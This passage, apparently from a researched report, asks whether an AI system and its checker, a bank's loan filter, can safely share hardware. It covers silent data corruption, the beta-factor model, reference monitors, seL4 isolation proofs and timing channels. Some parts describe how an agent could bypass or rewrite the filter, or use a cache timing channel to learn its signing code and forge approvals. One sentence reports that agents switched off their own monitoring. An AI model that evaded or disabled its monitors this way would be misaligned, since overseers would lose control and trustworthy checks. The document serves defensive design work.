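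Scholl is answering Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813. Freedman argues that licensed verifiers, working to government standards, could separate technical findings from political decisions. In Fathom's proposal, a developer that chooses certification gets some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that fails to uphold the standards can lose its licence. Scholl doubts that this threat would be strong enough. He points to the accountants of the failed crypto exchange FTX, who paid a fine of just $745,000. Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, did lose their customers, but he says that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

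His examples are all disasters, so they show that paid assessors can fail badly, but not how often. California's final law removes part of the temptation he describes. Early drafts of SB 813 made certification a defence in court, and a later draft made it grounds for presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the law as passed, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a developer gains less by finding a lenient verifier.

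The rules on fees, however, don't really answer him. Illinois and California both forbid payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer that dislikes this year's audit can hire a different auditor next year. An auditor who wants repeat business therefore still has a reason to please the developer.

Two remedies would directly change who pays the auditor or who chooses it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes a policy framework from the AI company Anthropic that suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common fund, so that they do not rely on any one developer. That would come close to IEEE's financial independence, although the framework is only a proposal and Anthropic would itself be among the companies evaluated. The other remedy is to assign auditors at random,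 which was also suggested for the rating agencies. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make Fathom's verifiers improve their methods. He's probably right, but that is an objection to relying on a market, and a government that cared more about candid audits than about competition could accept the loss.

Social ties, like money, can put pressure on auditors. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends and find it hard to criticise them. IEEE's annex gives a lower rating to verifiers who work alongside developers, for a related reason. But auditors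 who keep their distance from staff may learn very little. Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

*An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) describes an auditor whom a university voluntarily hired to review a chatbot that was supposed to answer general questions about dates and administration. She discovered that it had been opening students' personal records. The university's engineers had already seen this in their access logs and fixed it, but they hadn't officially recorded it because no rule required them to. Nobody had tried to deceive her. In her experience, most organisations keep no record of such near misses, so outsiders usually hear about a system's failures only if its builders are willing to tell them.

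## Can one hardware fault mislead both the AI and its checker?

The university's engineers could see in an access log that their chatbot had opened students' records, but some hardware faults leave no trace in any log, so even the machine's operators don't know anything went wrong. If such a fault gave a loan applicant the wrong score and also made the bank's filter approve it, neither the bank nor an outside auditor would have a reason to investigate. The reliability version of the critics' argument depends on faults like this, and companies with very large server fleets have spent several years counting them.

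### Flipped bits, defective cores and crashes

A *transient fault* happens once and leaves the hardware undamaged. For example, a cosmic ray might flip one bit during an addition. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a transient error as one that affects only the current calculation, so it does not affect the next run of the same calculation.

A *permanent defect* stays in the chip but may affect only certain calculations. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, describe one that made files disappear at Facebook. They traced the problem to a single processor core, number 59, in one server. The whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53 is 156, but core 59 returned 0 every time. It correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. Nothing unusual appeared in the server's logs.

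The files disappeared because Facebook's program skipped them. Before unpacking a compressed file, the program checked that the file's size was greater than zero. The check worked as intended, but Core 59 had incorrectly calculated a size of zero for a good file.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crashes from errors that the hardware or software detects, and from *silent data corruption*, which is a wrong result without any error signal. A *crash* is easier to notice than silent data corruption because a program or the whole machine stops. One type of failure can lead to another. At ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, a faulty GPU silently miscounted some data during training, and the program crashed a few steps later at a correct line of code.

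### Where would a checker notice?

Suppose the bank's serving program adds up an applicant's income from twelve payslips, using one core of the main processor, and passes the total to the model. A checker repeats the addition from the stored application and compares the totals. Whether it notices a problem depends on the fault and on where the checker runs:

| What goes wrong | Checker on the same core | On another core | On the GPU | On another server |
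|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bit flips during the addition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The core always gets this addition wrong | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A bit flips in the stored application, and nothing corrects it | no | no | no | yes, if it has its own copy |
| The serving program crashes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The whole server crashes | no | no | no | yes, if it expects regular signals from the first server |

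Moving the checker to a neighbouring core is enough to catch a defect like core 59's. The bank's server has 112 cores, so an administrator could reserve one for the checker without buying more hardware.

But the bank's real filter doesn't repeat the addition, so it would approve a wrong score from any of the four places in the table as long as the score broke no rule. A second server helps with this fault only if the bank also gives the checker a way to work out the right answer.

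### How often do chips miscalculate?

The first accounts from large companies appeared in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) reports that Google had found faulty cores that kept running and produced wrong answers, although most system software assumes a faulty core will stop. The paper calls these cores "mercurial" and describes them as extremely rare but common enough in a large fleet to be a distinct problem. A small change to a program can greatly change how often such a core produces wrong answers.

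Dixit and colleagues reported that Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective processors, whereas earlier studies, which injected artificial faults, had suggested a rate of about one in a million. Facebook's parent company, Meta (2025), puts silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices and links the increase to the denser circuits in AI chips. If that rate applied to the bank's GPUs, about one in 125 eight-GPU servers would contain a faulty GPU.

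*LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent GPU faults, reports that Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one silent corruption event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta's six were only 1.4% of the Llama 3 run's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). But a count of interruptions leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed.

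Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*) built Aegis, a program that checks calculations during training, to find hardware faults that go unnoticed. They ran it in ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours, and it found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. Only three of the incidents had caused a visible failure.

That is about one incident per two million GPU-hours. The bank's server uses about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, so at the same rate it would have one incident every 28 years. But that rate is an average across all GPUs, most of which never have an incident, and a defective GPU can have many. ByteDance also removed faulty GPUs as it found them, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second. If the bank never checks for faults, it would keep using a faulty GPU.

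Testing the server on delivery wouldn't rule out a hardware fault either. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance and found that only a quarter of the faults appeared before the GPUs went into service. Another 40% appeared after about a year, which the researchers attribute to wear in the circuits.

### What does error-correcting memory catch?

The usual example of a shared fault, a flipped bit in shared memory, is also the one that servers handle best. Servers normally use error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits with the data. A common scheme adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair one flipped bit, or detect two without repairing them. If a single bit flips in a stored income figure, the memory system repairs it as it reads the figure, before the serving program or the filter gets it.

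Error-correcting memory cannot detect a calculation error made by the processor. If a core adds up the payslips wrongly, the memory stores the wrong total with check bits that match it. Dixit and colleagues point out that many data paths inside a processor have no comparable protection. Zheng and colleagues could not tell defective GPUs from healthy ones by their memory-error counts, temperatures or clock speeds.

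Error correction can also miss memory faults. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory changed one bit of a stored number without triggering error correction. Aegis detected the change only because a later calculation no longer matched an earlier one.

### Can software find faults in the chip it runs on?

BRIK64 compares software that checks an AI system on the same hardware to a fire alarm inside a furnace, which implies that the software can't verify the system independently. ByteDance's results suggest that it often can, because Aegis ran its checks on the same GPUs that were doing the training.

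Aegis has two main methods. Training software already does some calculations twice to save memory, so Aegis compares a short fingerprint of each result. For matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work, it uses a checksum. If C is the product of matrices A and B, and **1** is a column of ones, then

C**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the computed product of A and B. The right side gets the same totals with much less arithmetic, without multiplying A by B in full. Rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a chip with no fault, so Aegis adds the totals in higher precision than the training itself uses. If the totals still look wrong, Aegis repeats the suspicious calculation when the GPU is idle and compares the results bit by bit.

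Lei and colleagues tried this on eight machines with known faults, running the training job ten times on each. Aegis found all eight, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found two. The comparison somewhat understates how well the diagnostics work, because ByteDance had already used offline tests to remove the GPUs that such tests catch easily. In normal use, Aegis slowed training by less than 1%, and other methods found only one faulty GPU that it had missed.

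Repeating a calculation works well against transient faults, because such a fault is unlikely to hit both runs in the same way. Xia and colleagues therefore run one sensitive part of a language model's training twice. Their full set of protections kept training close to normal when they injected faults, and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

Permanent defects are harder to catch with a rerun. If a defect produces the same wrong answer on a random fraction *p* of runs, a rerun on the same chip will miss a wrong answer with probability *p*. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU, and one run went wrong. At that rate, a rerun would expose the error about 98% of the time. For core 59, *p* was 1 on the inputs that triggered the defect, so a rerun on that core would give the same wrong answer.

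Each fault that Aegis found recurred on the same GPU, but none appeared on every run. This may be partly because Aegis looks for disagreement between runs, so it tends to miss a fault that affects every run in the same way. Zheng and colleagues replayed the training jobs that had raised alarms and found that some defective GPUs went wrong on every replay and others only once in 100 million. They therefore compare a suspect GPU with a healthy one.

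Another way to find a repeatable defect is to give the chip a problem whose answer is already known. Core 59's defect shows up because it returns 0 when the correct answer is 156. Meta (2022) reported that short tests running alongside ordinary work could find 70% of its fleet's corruptions within 15 days. The other 30% needed tests on machines that were out of normal service. Both kinds of test are software running on the suspect hardware, and only the correct answers have to come from elsewhere.

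A hardware defect may also affect the AI but not its checker. In one GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, the errors came from the matrix circuits in a single part of the chip, while the ordinary arithmetic circuits in that part computed correct results from the same inputs. A filter that compares a few whole numbers uses very little of the hardware that a large neural network uses, so a defect can corrupt the network's output without affecting the filter.

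### Why does a small overlap matter so much?

Engineers have a simple way to estimate what sharing costs, called the *beta-factor model*. Take two *channels*, such as an AI system and its checker, that each fail with probability *q*. Let β be the share of those failures that are *common-cause failures*, where one event makes both channels fail. Then

P(both fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)².

The βq part is the chance that a shared cause disables both. The squared part is the chance that they fail separately but at the same time. With an invented *q* of 0.001, or one failure in a thousand uses, the results are:

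| β | From a shared cause | From coincidence | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00000098 | about 0.000011 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00000081 | about 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 |

If the AI and its checker each fail with probability *q* = 0.001, and a fraction β = 1% of those failures are common to both, joint failures are about 11 times as frequent as they would be with no overlap. This is because a coincidental joint failure requires two rare events, while a shared cause requires only one. The two kinds of joint failure are about equally frequent when β equals *q*, and shared failures are more frequent when β is higher. Making both channels more reliable doesn't change this, because halving *q* cuts coincidental failures to a quarter but shared failures only to a half. At β = 1, every failure affects both channels, so the checker adds nothing.

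As critics say, a small overlap can undo most of the benefit of a good checker. But β covers every common cause, and faulty hardware may contribute very little of it. Suppose the bank scores 10,000 applications a day and the model gets 2% of them wrong, as in the earlier example. That is 200 wrong scores a day, or about two million in the 28 years between hardware incidents. A defective GPU might spoil many scores before anyone noticed, but even 2,000 would be only about one in a thousand of the model's errors. Those would count towards β only if the same defect also stopped the filter from catching them. By comparison, a shared difficulty with self-employed applicants let through half of all the model's errors in the earlier example.

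This estimate is rough because ByteDance's figures come from training rather than from scoring loans, and they include only the incidents that someone found. Some causes can also affect both the AI and its checker even when they run on different cores. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists high temperatures and heavy workloads among the factors that make silent corruption more likely, so a broken fan could raise the risk for every program on the server.

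Estimating β properly would require records of joint failures. *Common Cause Failure*, a wiki entry about AI in nuclear safety, points out that the standard methods rely on past failures of similar equipment, and that no such history exists for the reasoning errors of language models. Hardware failures are somewhat better documented, but the fleet studies count defective chips and spoiled training runs, not how often one chip misled both a program and its checker, which the bank would need to know.

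### Does it matter if both crash?

Defenders of shared hardware can reasonably argue that crashes need not cause wrong decisions. A power cut that stops both programs produces none, and if only the filter crashes, the bank can still block unchecked scores by requiring the filter's explicit approval for each one. Engineers say that such a system *fails closed*, whereas one that lets decisions through when the checker doesn't respond *fails open*. Dobrin and Chmiel require their control program to fail closed.

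This reply rules out many of the items on the critics' list. The two programs may share a power supply, an operating system and firmware, but as long as these fail by stopping, sharing them cannot let a bad decision through.

Stopping when a check fails can also do harm. Facebook lost data because its file-size check halted processing when a number looked wrong. At Rubrik, a data-security company, one processor instruction on one cloud machine sometimes gave the wrong answer. Integrity checks in the company's encryption then failed, and some data could not be decrypted until engineers found the cause (Rubrik, 2026). A bank that blocks a sound loan also harms somebody, although it can usually correct the mistake later.

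Some machines need protection that keeps working through a fault. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot whose safety software runs on two separate boards. The boards exchange regular heartbeat signals, and if one fails, the other keeps monitoring for people in the robot's path while the first restarts. The design assumes that only one board fails at a time. A single server cannot provide this continuity, so critics are right to demand separate hardware where protection must be uninterrupted.

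Failing closed also works only for checkers that grant permission. The bank's behaviour monitor only issues warnings, so if it crashes, the model carries on scoring applications and the lack of warnings looks the same as normal operation. The bank could have the monitor send heartbeats and program the server to stop scoring when they cease. It would also have to keep staff from setting the filter to fail open on a busy day, since that would remove the safeguard without any hardware fault.

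Failing closed does not protect against a checker that keeps running but gives wrong answers. Fifteen of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure, so nothing would have triggered a fail-closed system. A fault could make the bank's filter wrong without stopping it, by corrupting either its answer or the process that produces the answer.

A damaged answer is fairly easy to guard against. If the filter signals approval with a single bit, one flip can turn a refusal into an approval. If approval is instead a 64-bit code calculated from the application and the score, random damage would produce the right code about once in 18 billion billion attempts. (An intruder who learned how to calculate the code could forge it, but that is no accident.)

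A fault in the filter's judgement is harder to catch, because a filter that wrongly accepts a score will still issue a valid code. The bank could borrow Meta's method and, every few minutes, send the filter a made-up refusal with no reason attached. If the filter accepts it, the server stops scoring. This test would reveal a steady defect but miss one that affects only particular values, unless it included those values. Core 59, for example, would have passed any test that used 52 instead of 53.

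The bank could also run a copy of the filter on each of two cores and release a score only when both copies approve it. A defect in one core would then be unlikely to let a bad score through. Both copies would still read the same stored application, so neither would catch a change to it that the memory's error correction missed.

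## Can software keep an AI away from a checker on the same machine?

Running two copies of the filter on two cores protects the bank against a defective core, but not against an AI agent that can rewrite both copies. The security version of the critics' argument is about such an agent, and it depends on whether software can stop one program from changing another when both use the same processor and memory. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for more than fifty years, because it comes up whenever people who don't trust each other share a computer.

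### Three conditions from 1972

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. Its existing solution was to buy separate computers for separate work, which was expensive. It asked a panel for something better, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's conclusions. The panel thought secure sharing might cut the cost of running computers that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent, partly by removing the need for separate machines.

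The panel worried most about a *malicious user*, somebody with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's files. Guards and locked doors can't stop such a user. The panel's answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each program and a column for each thing it might use. On the bank's server, the loan model's row would be blank in the column for the filter's rules.

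The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- *Always invoked*: no program can get at anything without passing the check.
- *Tamperproof*: no program can alter the check.
- *Small enough to verify*: people can analyse and test all of it.

The third condition is necessary because without it nobody could know whether the first two hold. Anderson explains that any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamperproof and small.

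A Honeywell computer of the time shows how a system could fail. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call on the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran with that limit switched off. The operating system and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which the panel considered far too many to check completely.

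Anderson was also unimpressed by "tiger teams", the experts whom organisations asked to break into their systems. Every known team had succeeded. But even if one had failed, he argued, the owner would have learned only that the system's security was unknown, since a team can't show that it has found every flaw.

The panel did think that the computers of 1972 could safely serve users who sent queries but didn't write programs, as long as trustworthy people had built the software. The bank's loan model is much like one of those users, since it receives an application and returns a score with some text. An AI agent that can run commands is much more like the malicious programmer.

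### How do the four placements score?

The filter is also a kind of reference monitor, because every score should pass through it on the way to the loan officer. Anderson's conditions therefore apply to the filter and to everything that protects it. Together these make up what security engineers call the *trusted computing base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

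| Placement | Always invoked? | Tamperproof? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process as the serving program | only if the serving program always calls it | no | no, because the whole serving program counts |
| Another process | yes, if scores can leave only through the filter | as long as the kernel holds | not on an ordinary operating system |
| Another virtual machine | yes, if only the filter's machine has a route out | as long as the hypervisor holds | possible, with a small hypervisor and a small system under the filter |
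| Second server | yes, if the only cable out runs through it | as long as the AI cannot break in over the network | possible, with a small system on that server |

The first column depends mostly on how the bank connects its machines. If the bank buys a second server for its filter but leaves the model's server connected directly to the loan officers' computers, an agent can bypass the filter. Dobrin and Chmiel address this by requiring that every consequential action go through their control program. However small that program is, the bank must also trust the operating system beneath it.

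Second servers also do poorly in the last column, because a filter that runs on Ubuntu has an enormous trusted computing base on either machine. A second server does give the AI less to attack, since the AI can only send it messages, whereas a program on the same operating system can make several hundred kinds of request to the kernel. A filter that is itself a large neural network fails the third condition on any machine, because nobody knows how to test such a network completely.

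### Making one computer behave like several

Kernel designers in the 1970s took up Anderson's idea and tried to build one mechanism that enforced one rule over a whole system. Even printing caused problems. A print spooler, the program that holds documents until the printer is free, has to read everybody's documents and delete them after printing. Under the military rule, a program cleared to read secret documents could not alter less secret ones, so the spooler could not delete the less secret documents. Designers exempted it from the rule. They then had to verify the kernel together with the spooler and every other exception, without a precise statement of what to prove.

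Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, suggests that the designer first imagine each program on its own computer, with cables only between those that need to communicate. The bank would have separate computers for the model, the filter and the program that runs the network connection. One cable would connect the model to the filter, and another would connect the filter to the network program. Because no cable connects the model directly to the network program, every score has to go through the filter.

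The designer then puts all three on a single processor under a *separation kernel*, whose only task is to make the shared machine indistinguishable, to each program, from a computer of its own. If the kernel does this, Rushby argues, the shared machine is as secure as the separate ones would have been. The kernel doesn't have to implement the lending rules, which stay in the filter, where somebody can examine them separately.

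Proving that a kernel does this takes two steps. The first is to cut the permitted cables. Inside one machine, a "cable" is a piece of memory that one program writes and another reads. Suppose the model and the filter share a piece called X. In the proof, the model gets a private copy, X₁, and the filter gets another, X₂. If the two programs are now completely isolated, X must have been the only connection between them.

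The second step is to prove that isolation. Let *s* be the state of the whole machine, M(*s*) the part of it that would be in the model's own computer, and F(*s*) the part that would be in the filter's. Suppose the machine carries out an operation for the model and moves from *s* to *s*′. Two things must be true:

M(*s*′) = the state that the model's own computer would have reached from M(*s*)

F(*s*′) = F(*s*)

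The first equation means that the result for the model depends only on the model's own state. The second means that the model's operation changes nothing in the filter's computer. If the filter rejects scores below 0.6 and an operation by the model could change that threshold to 0.1, the second equation would be false and the proof would fail. Both equations must also hold with the model and the filter swapped.

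Rushby adds four conditions for devices and for the order in which things happen:

- Activity by a program's own devices affects it in a way that depends only on that activity and on the program's own state.
- Other programs' devices do not affect it at all.
- The outputs of its devices depend only on its own state.
- So does the next operation that the machine carries out for it.

Unlike the method kernel designers were using at the time, these conditions can deal with interrupts, the signals a device sends to make the processor respond to it.

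Rushby's example is a kernel that a British government laboratory had built for a PDP-11/34, a small computer of the period, and that fitted into about 5,000 words of memory. Each program had a fixed area of memory and kept the processor until it released it. A program that never released the processor would have stopped all the others, which Rushby counts as a problem of reliability rather than security. A bank could also accept this problem if its filter fails closed.

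The paper sets out what one would have to prove but does not report a finished proof for this kernel. The word "indistinguishable" is also too strong, because the six conditions cover what each program finds in its computer but not how long it waits to find it. A program with a clock might still detect that it is sharing the machine.

### What have seL4's developers proved?

seL4 is an operating-system kernel from a research group in Sydney called Trustworthy Systems. It is a *microkernel*, which means that file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and the kernel does little more than keep programs apart and let them communicate where they have permission.

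In 2009 the group finished a proof that the kernel's code does what its specification describes. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the kernel's size at that point as 8,700 lines of the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. The proof covered 7,500 of the C lines and was itself about 200,000 lines long, or 3,500 pages. People wrote it, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, says the work took 11 person-years. He gives the kernel's current size as 10,000 to 12,000 lines, while the proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

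The seL4 project now lists several properties that it has proved, though not all of them for every type of processor:

- *Functional correctness*: the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes and does nothing else.
- *Binary correctness*: the machine code that the processor runs does the same as the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
- *Integrity*: a program cannot change data without permission.
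- *Availability*: a program cannot interfere with another's use of resources without permission.
- *Confidentiality*: a program cannot learn another's information without permission.

Functional correctness alone would not be enough for the bank, because a kernel can correctly follow a specification that allows harmful behavior. The last three properties show that the specification itself keeps programs apart. Integrity matters most for a checker.

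The kernel enforces permissions through *capabilities*. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies one object and specifies what its holder may do with it. Heiser describes a layout in which several untrusted programs can each communicate only with one trusted program, so anything they exchange has to go through it. The bank could use this layout by running Linux and the model's serving program in a virtual machine on top of seL4, with a single channel to the filter. Only the filter would have a channel to the network card's driver. The model could not bypass or change the filter, and the kernel that guarantees this is small enough for people to have verified it. In principle, this meets Anderson's conditions on a single machine, provided that the filter and the other programs it relies on are also small enough to check.

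The bank would have to set the permissions correctly. If an engineer mistakenly gave the model's virtual machine write access to the filter's memory, seL4 would allow the writes. Some versions of seL4 reduce this risk with a verified program that sets up the machine to match a written description of which components may use which resources.

The proof also doesn't cover whether the filter applies sensible rules. But it may be feasible to verify a small filter. The Sydney group builds an operating system called LionsOS on seL4. In one example LionsOS system, most components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and Heiser reports early signs that automatic tools can verify components of that size one at a time.

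The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009, despite continual testing and more than ten years of use. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's account of its own work, and Heiser is one of seL4's creators, but the code and proofs are public, so anyone can rerun the proof checker. Heiser also says that DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited hackers at a 2021 conference to take over a drone that ran seL4, and none succeeded, though by Anderson's standard for tiger teams this is weak evidence compared with the proof.

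### What do the proofs assume?

Every proof about a computer starts from assumptions about the physical machine. *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind seL4's proofs, several of which matter for an AI server.

The proof's most basic assumption is that the hardware works. Anderson made the same assumption in 1972 and thought that hardware faults had rarely affected security. If a cosmic ray changes a number in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. A defective core like Facebook's core 59 could also make a verified kernel misbehave, so seL4 is no rebuttal to the reliability version of the critics' argument.

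Engineers can shrink this assumption a little. A post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security blog run by Cambridge researchers, describes a proof about Morello, a prototype processor design from the chip company Arm that adds capabilities to the processor's instructions. The proof shows that no program can use those instructions to give itself more access than it started with, except at defined points where control passes to another part of the system. The researchers found three mistakes in the design that would have broken this rule, and Arm corrected them before it made the chips. The proof covers only the design, and the researchers write that proving the finished chip correct is beyond the state of the art.

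The proof also doesn't cover some of the kernel's own code, including about 340 lines of assembly on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The developers have reviewed these lines by hand.

The proof also makes the more awkward assumption that devices with *direct memory access* (DMA) are absent or well behaved. DMA lets a device read and write main memory without going through the processor. Rushby's example kernel banned it altogether, but a bank can't do that on a GPU server, because the GPUs and network cards need DMA to move data. The model's arithmetic therefore runs on devices that the proof assumes are well behaved. seL4's developers say that anyone who wants the proof to hold on a system with DMA must verify the drivers for these devices, which would be a huge job for a GPU driver. LionsOS instead contains unverified drivers by putting each one in a virtual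 machine and using an *IOMMU*, which restricts a device to the memory assigned to it. The bank would then also depend on the IOMMU and its settings.

The proofs also cover only one processor core at a time. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on a version for several cores, and in March 2026 Heiser still listed multicore verification as in progress. The bank's server has Intel processors with 112 cores in total. seL4's developers say that their support for Intel's virtual-machine features is unverified and that people have found defects in it. The bank could run seL4 on this server in the way described above, but nobody has fully verified that configuration.

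An AI that can't touch the filter might still slow it down by keeping the processor busy. A newer version of seL4 can limit each program to a fixed share of processor time, such as 2 microseconds in every 10. The verification of that version is unfinished, and Heiser expects it in 2027.

### Can the AI learn from how long things take?

The best-known gap in the proofs is timing channels, which can arise from the shared cache mentioned in the critics' second premise. A *timing channel* passes information between programs because one affects how fast the other runs. If the filter pushes the model's data out of the shared cache and the model can measure the delay, the model learns something about what the filter was doing without reading anything it wasn't allowed to read. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels because it relies on a description of the processor that leaves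 out how long instructions take.

A timing channel matters more if the filter has secrets. The channel may reveal something about the filter, but it does not let the AI change the filter's rules, so the bank loses little if those rules are already public. If the filter signs its approvals with a secret code, however, an agent that worked out the code from the leak could forge approvals. An agent that can run its own programs could exploit a timing channel much more easily than the loan model, which has no clock and only fills in a score and a paragraph.

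Operating systems can defend against timing channels with a technique called *time protection*, which Ge, Yarom, Chothia and Heiser published in 2019. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, explains its three parts:

- The kernel divides the larger cache, so that each program has its own portion and cannot push out the other's data.
- When a core switches from one program to another, the kernel resets the small cache and other temporary records on that core to fixed contents.
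- After the reset, it waits until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next program. Without the wait, the length of the reset could itself give something away.

The idea is to apply Rushby's test to time as well as memory, so that a program's speed no longer depends on what another program on the same machine did.

Sison describes a complication that closely matches the bank's arrangement, in which information should flow from the model to the filter but not back. If the model leaves its score in a page of shared memory, the filter's use of that page can change how quickly the model reaches it next time, which leaks a little information back to the model. Dividing the larger cache does not prevent this leak, because both programs use the page. The kernel must also clear that page's data from the cache at each switch.

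The 2019 team built time protection into seL4 and tested it on Arm and Intel-type (x86) processors. Later researchers moved it to RISC-V, an open processor design, with extra hardware support. But testing has the weakness that Anderson saw in tiger teams, and a proof has taken longer. In March 2026, Heiser wrote that seL4's verification could not yet rule out timing leaks, but that work on this was in progress. In July 2026, Sison presented work on how to verify time protection.

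### How much does an ordinary server have to get right?

Few banks run seL4, and this bank's server came with Ubuntu. Heiser says mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. A common rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines, which gives 20,000 to 60,000 bugs for a system of 20 million lines. A kernel of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30 before anyone verified it. Most bugs don't affect security, and a server never runs much of the code, such as drivers for hardware it doesn't have. Still, Heiser counts about ten critical exploits a year in the public list of Linux vulnerabilities.

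Could somebody simply verify Linux? The effort of a proof grows roughly with the square of the length of the specification, according to Heiser. If seL4 took 11 person-years, a kernel with a specification ten times as long would take about 1,100. Splitting a system into *k* separate modules could in theory reduce the work to 1/*k* of that, but only if the modules really are separate, and the parts of a kernel depend heavily on each other. This is why seL4's developers moved as much as they could out of the kernel. One of the group's network drivers, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in the Linux driver for the same device. (The bank could still run Linux on top of seL4 for the model's benefit. It just wouldn't be part of what protects the filter.)

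The GPU adds more code to trust. If the bank runs the model and a neural-network monitor on the same GPU, each process normally has its own memory addresses, and the GPU's hardware blocks it from reading or writing the other's memory. For stronger separation, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can split into up to seven partitions, each with its own computing units and its own share of the GPU's memory and second-level cache. Dividing the cache this way resembles time protection. The partitions still share a power supply, a driver and the chip's firmware, and as far as is publicly known, nobody has proved the whole arrangement correct, as seL4's developers have done for their kernel. Some GPUs also offer trusted execution environments, which add protection against the machine's operator.

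### When isolation fails

Researchers have shown that isolation between programs that share a processor or GPU sometimes fails. Mickens and colleagues would have engineers formally verify the supervising hypervisor's code even when the hypervisor has its own cores and memory.

An AI can also escape supervision without defeating any isolation. In 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had switched off their own monitoring. A verified kernel protects a monitor from programs that lack permission to stop it. But if the operator has given an agent that permission, perhaps so that it can restart services, the kernel will let the agent stop the monitor. The bank therefore has to keep an agent's permissions narrow whether the monitor runs on the same server or on another one the agent can log in to.

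### Which premises do the proofs refute?

The critics' third premise is that anything the AI and its checker share can fail for both, and that anyone who alters a shared part alters it for both. The seL4 kernel is a counterexample to the second claim when the AI does the altering. Its developers have proved that, if the hardware works and the settings are correct, two programs can use the same memory chips while one has no means of changing the other's portion.

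Grassby also makes the broader claim that a security mechanism on the same layer as a threat is ultimately vulnerable to it. If "layer" means chip, the seL4 proof shows that this claim is too strong. He could reply that a kernel is on a different layer from ordinary programs because the processor gives it powers they don't have. That reading is fair, and it fits his own example of malware that disables antivirus software. But processors have offered this kind of privilege for decades, so on that reading his argument doesn't show that a separate governance chip is needed.

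The proofs don't address the first half of the premise, because they assume that the hardware works. The critics are also still right about the cache. Someone may eventually prove that time protection works, but for now a bank that needs to hide its checker's activity from an agent on the same processor has only test results to rely on.

The proofs also don't help a regulator who distrusts the bank. An administrator could replace seL4 with an altered kernel that the proofs don't cover. To rule this out, the regulator would need evidence of what software the server had started, which attestation is meant to provide.

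No proof of isolation applies to the bank's existing server, which runs Ubuntu and has 112 cores and eight GPUs. That matters little for the loan model. But if the bank replaced the model with an agent that could run commands, the filter would be safe only as long as the agent didn't find a flaw in Ubuntu before the bank installed the fix.

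## How much private hardware does a checker need?

If the bank cannot rely on Ubuntu to protect its checker from an agent, it could give the checker some hardware that the agent cannot reach. A second eight-GPU server could repeat every calculation and compare the results, but that would double the cost. Computer scientists have known since the 1970s that checking an answer can take far less work than producing it. For some jobs, a checker can do nearly all its work on the shared machine and needs only a small processor and a few kilobytes of memory of its own.

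### What may a checker assume?

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, developed the idea of checking each answer as a program produces it, instead of proving the program correct in advance. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, quote Blum's definition. It applies to problems that have one right answer for each input. The checker receives a program P, an input I and a number k that sets the level of confidence. It may use random numbers, and it may run P on other inputs of its own choice. Two things must then be true:

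- If P is correct on every input, the checker answers "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
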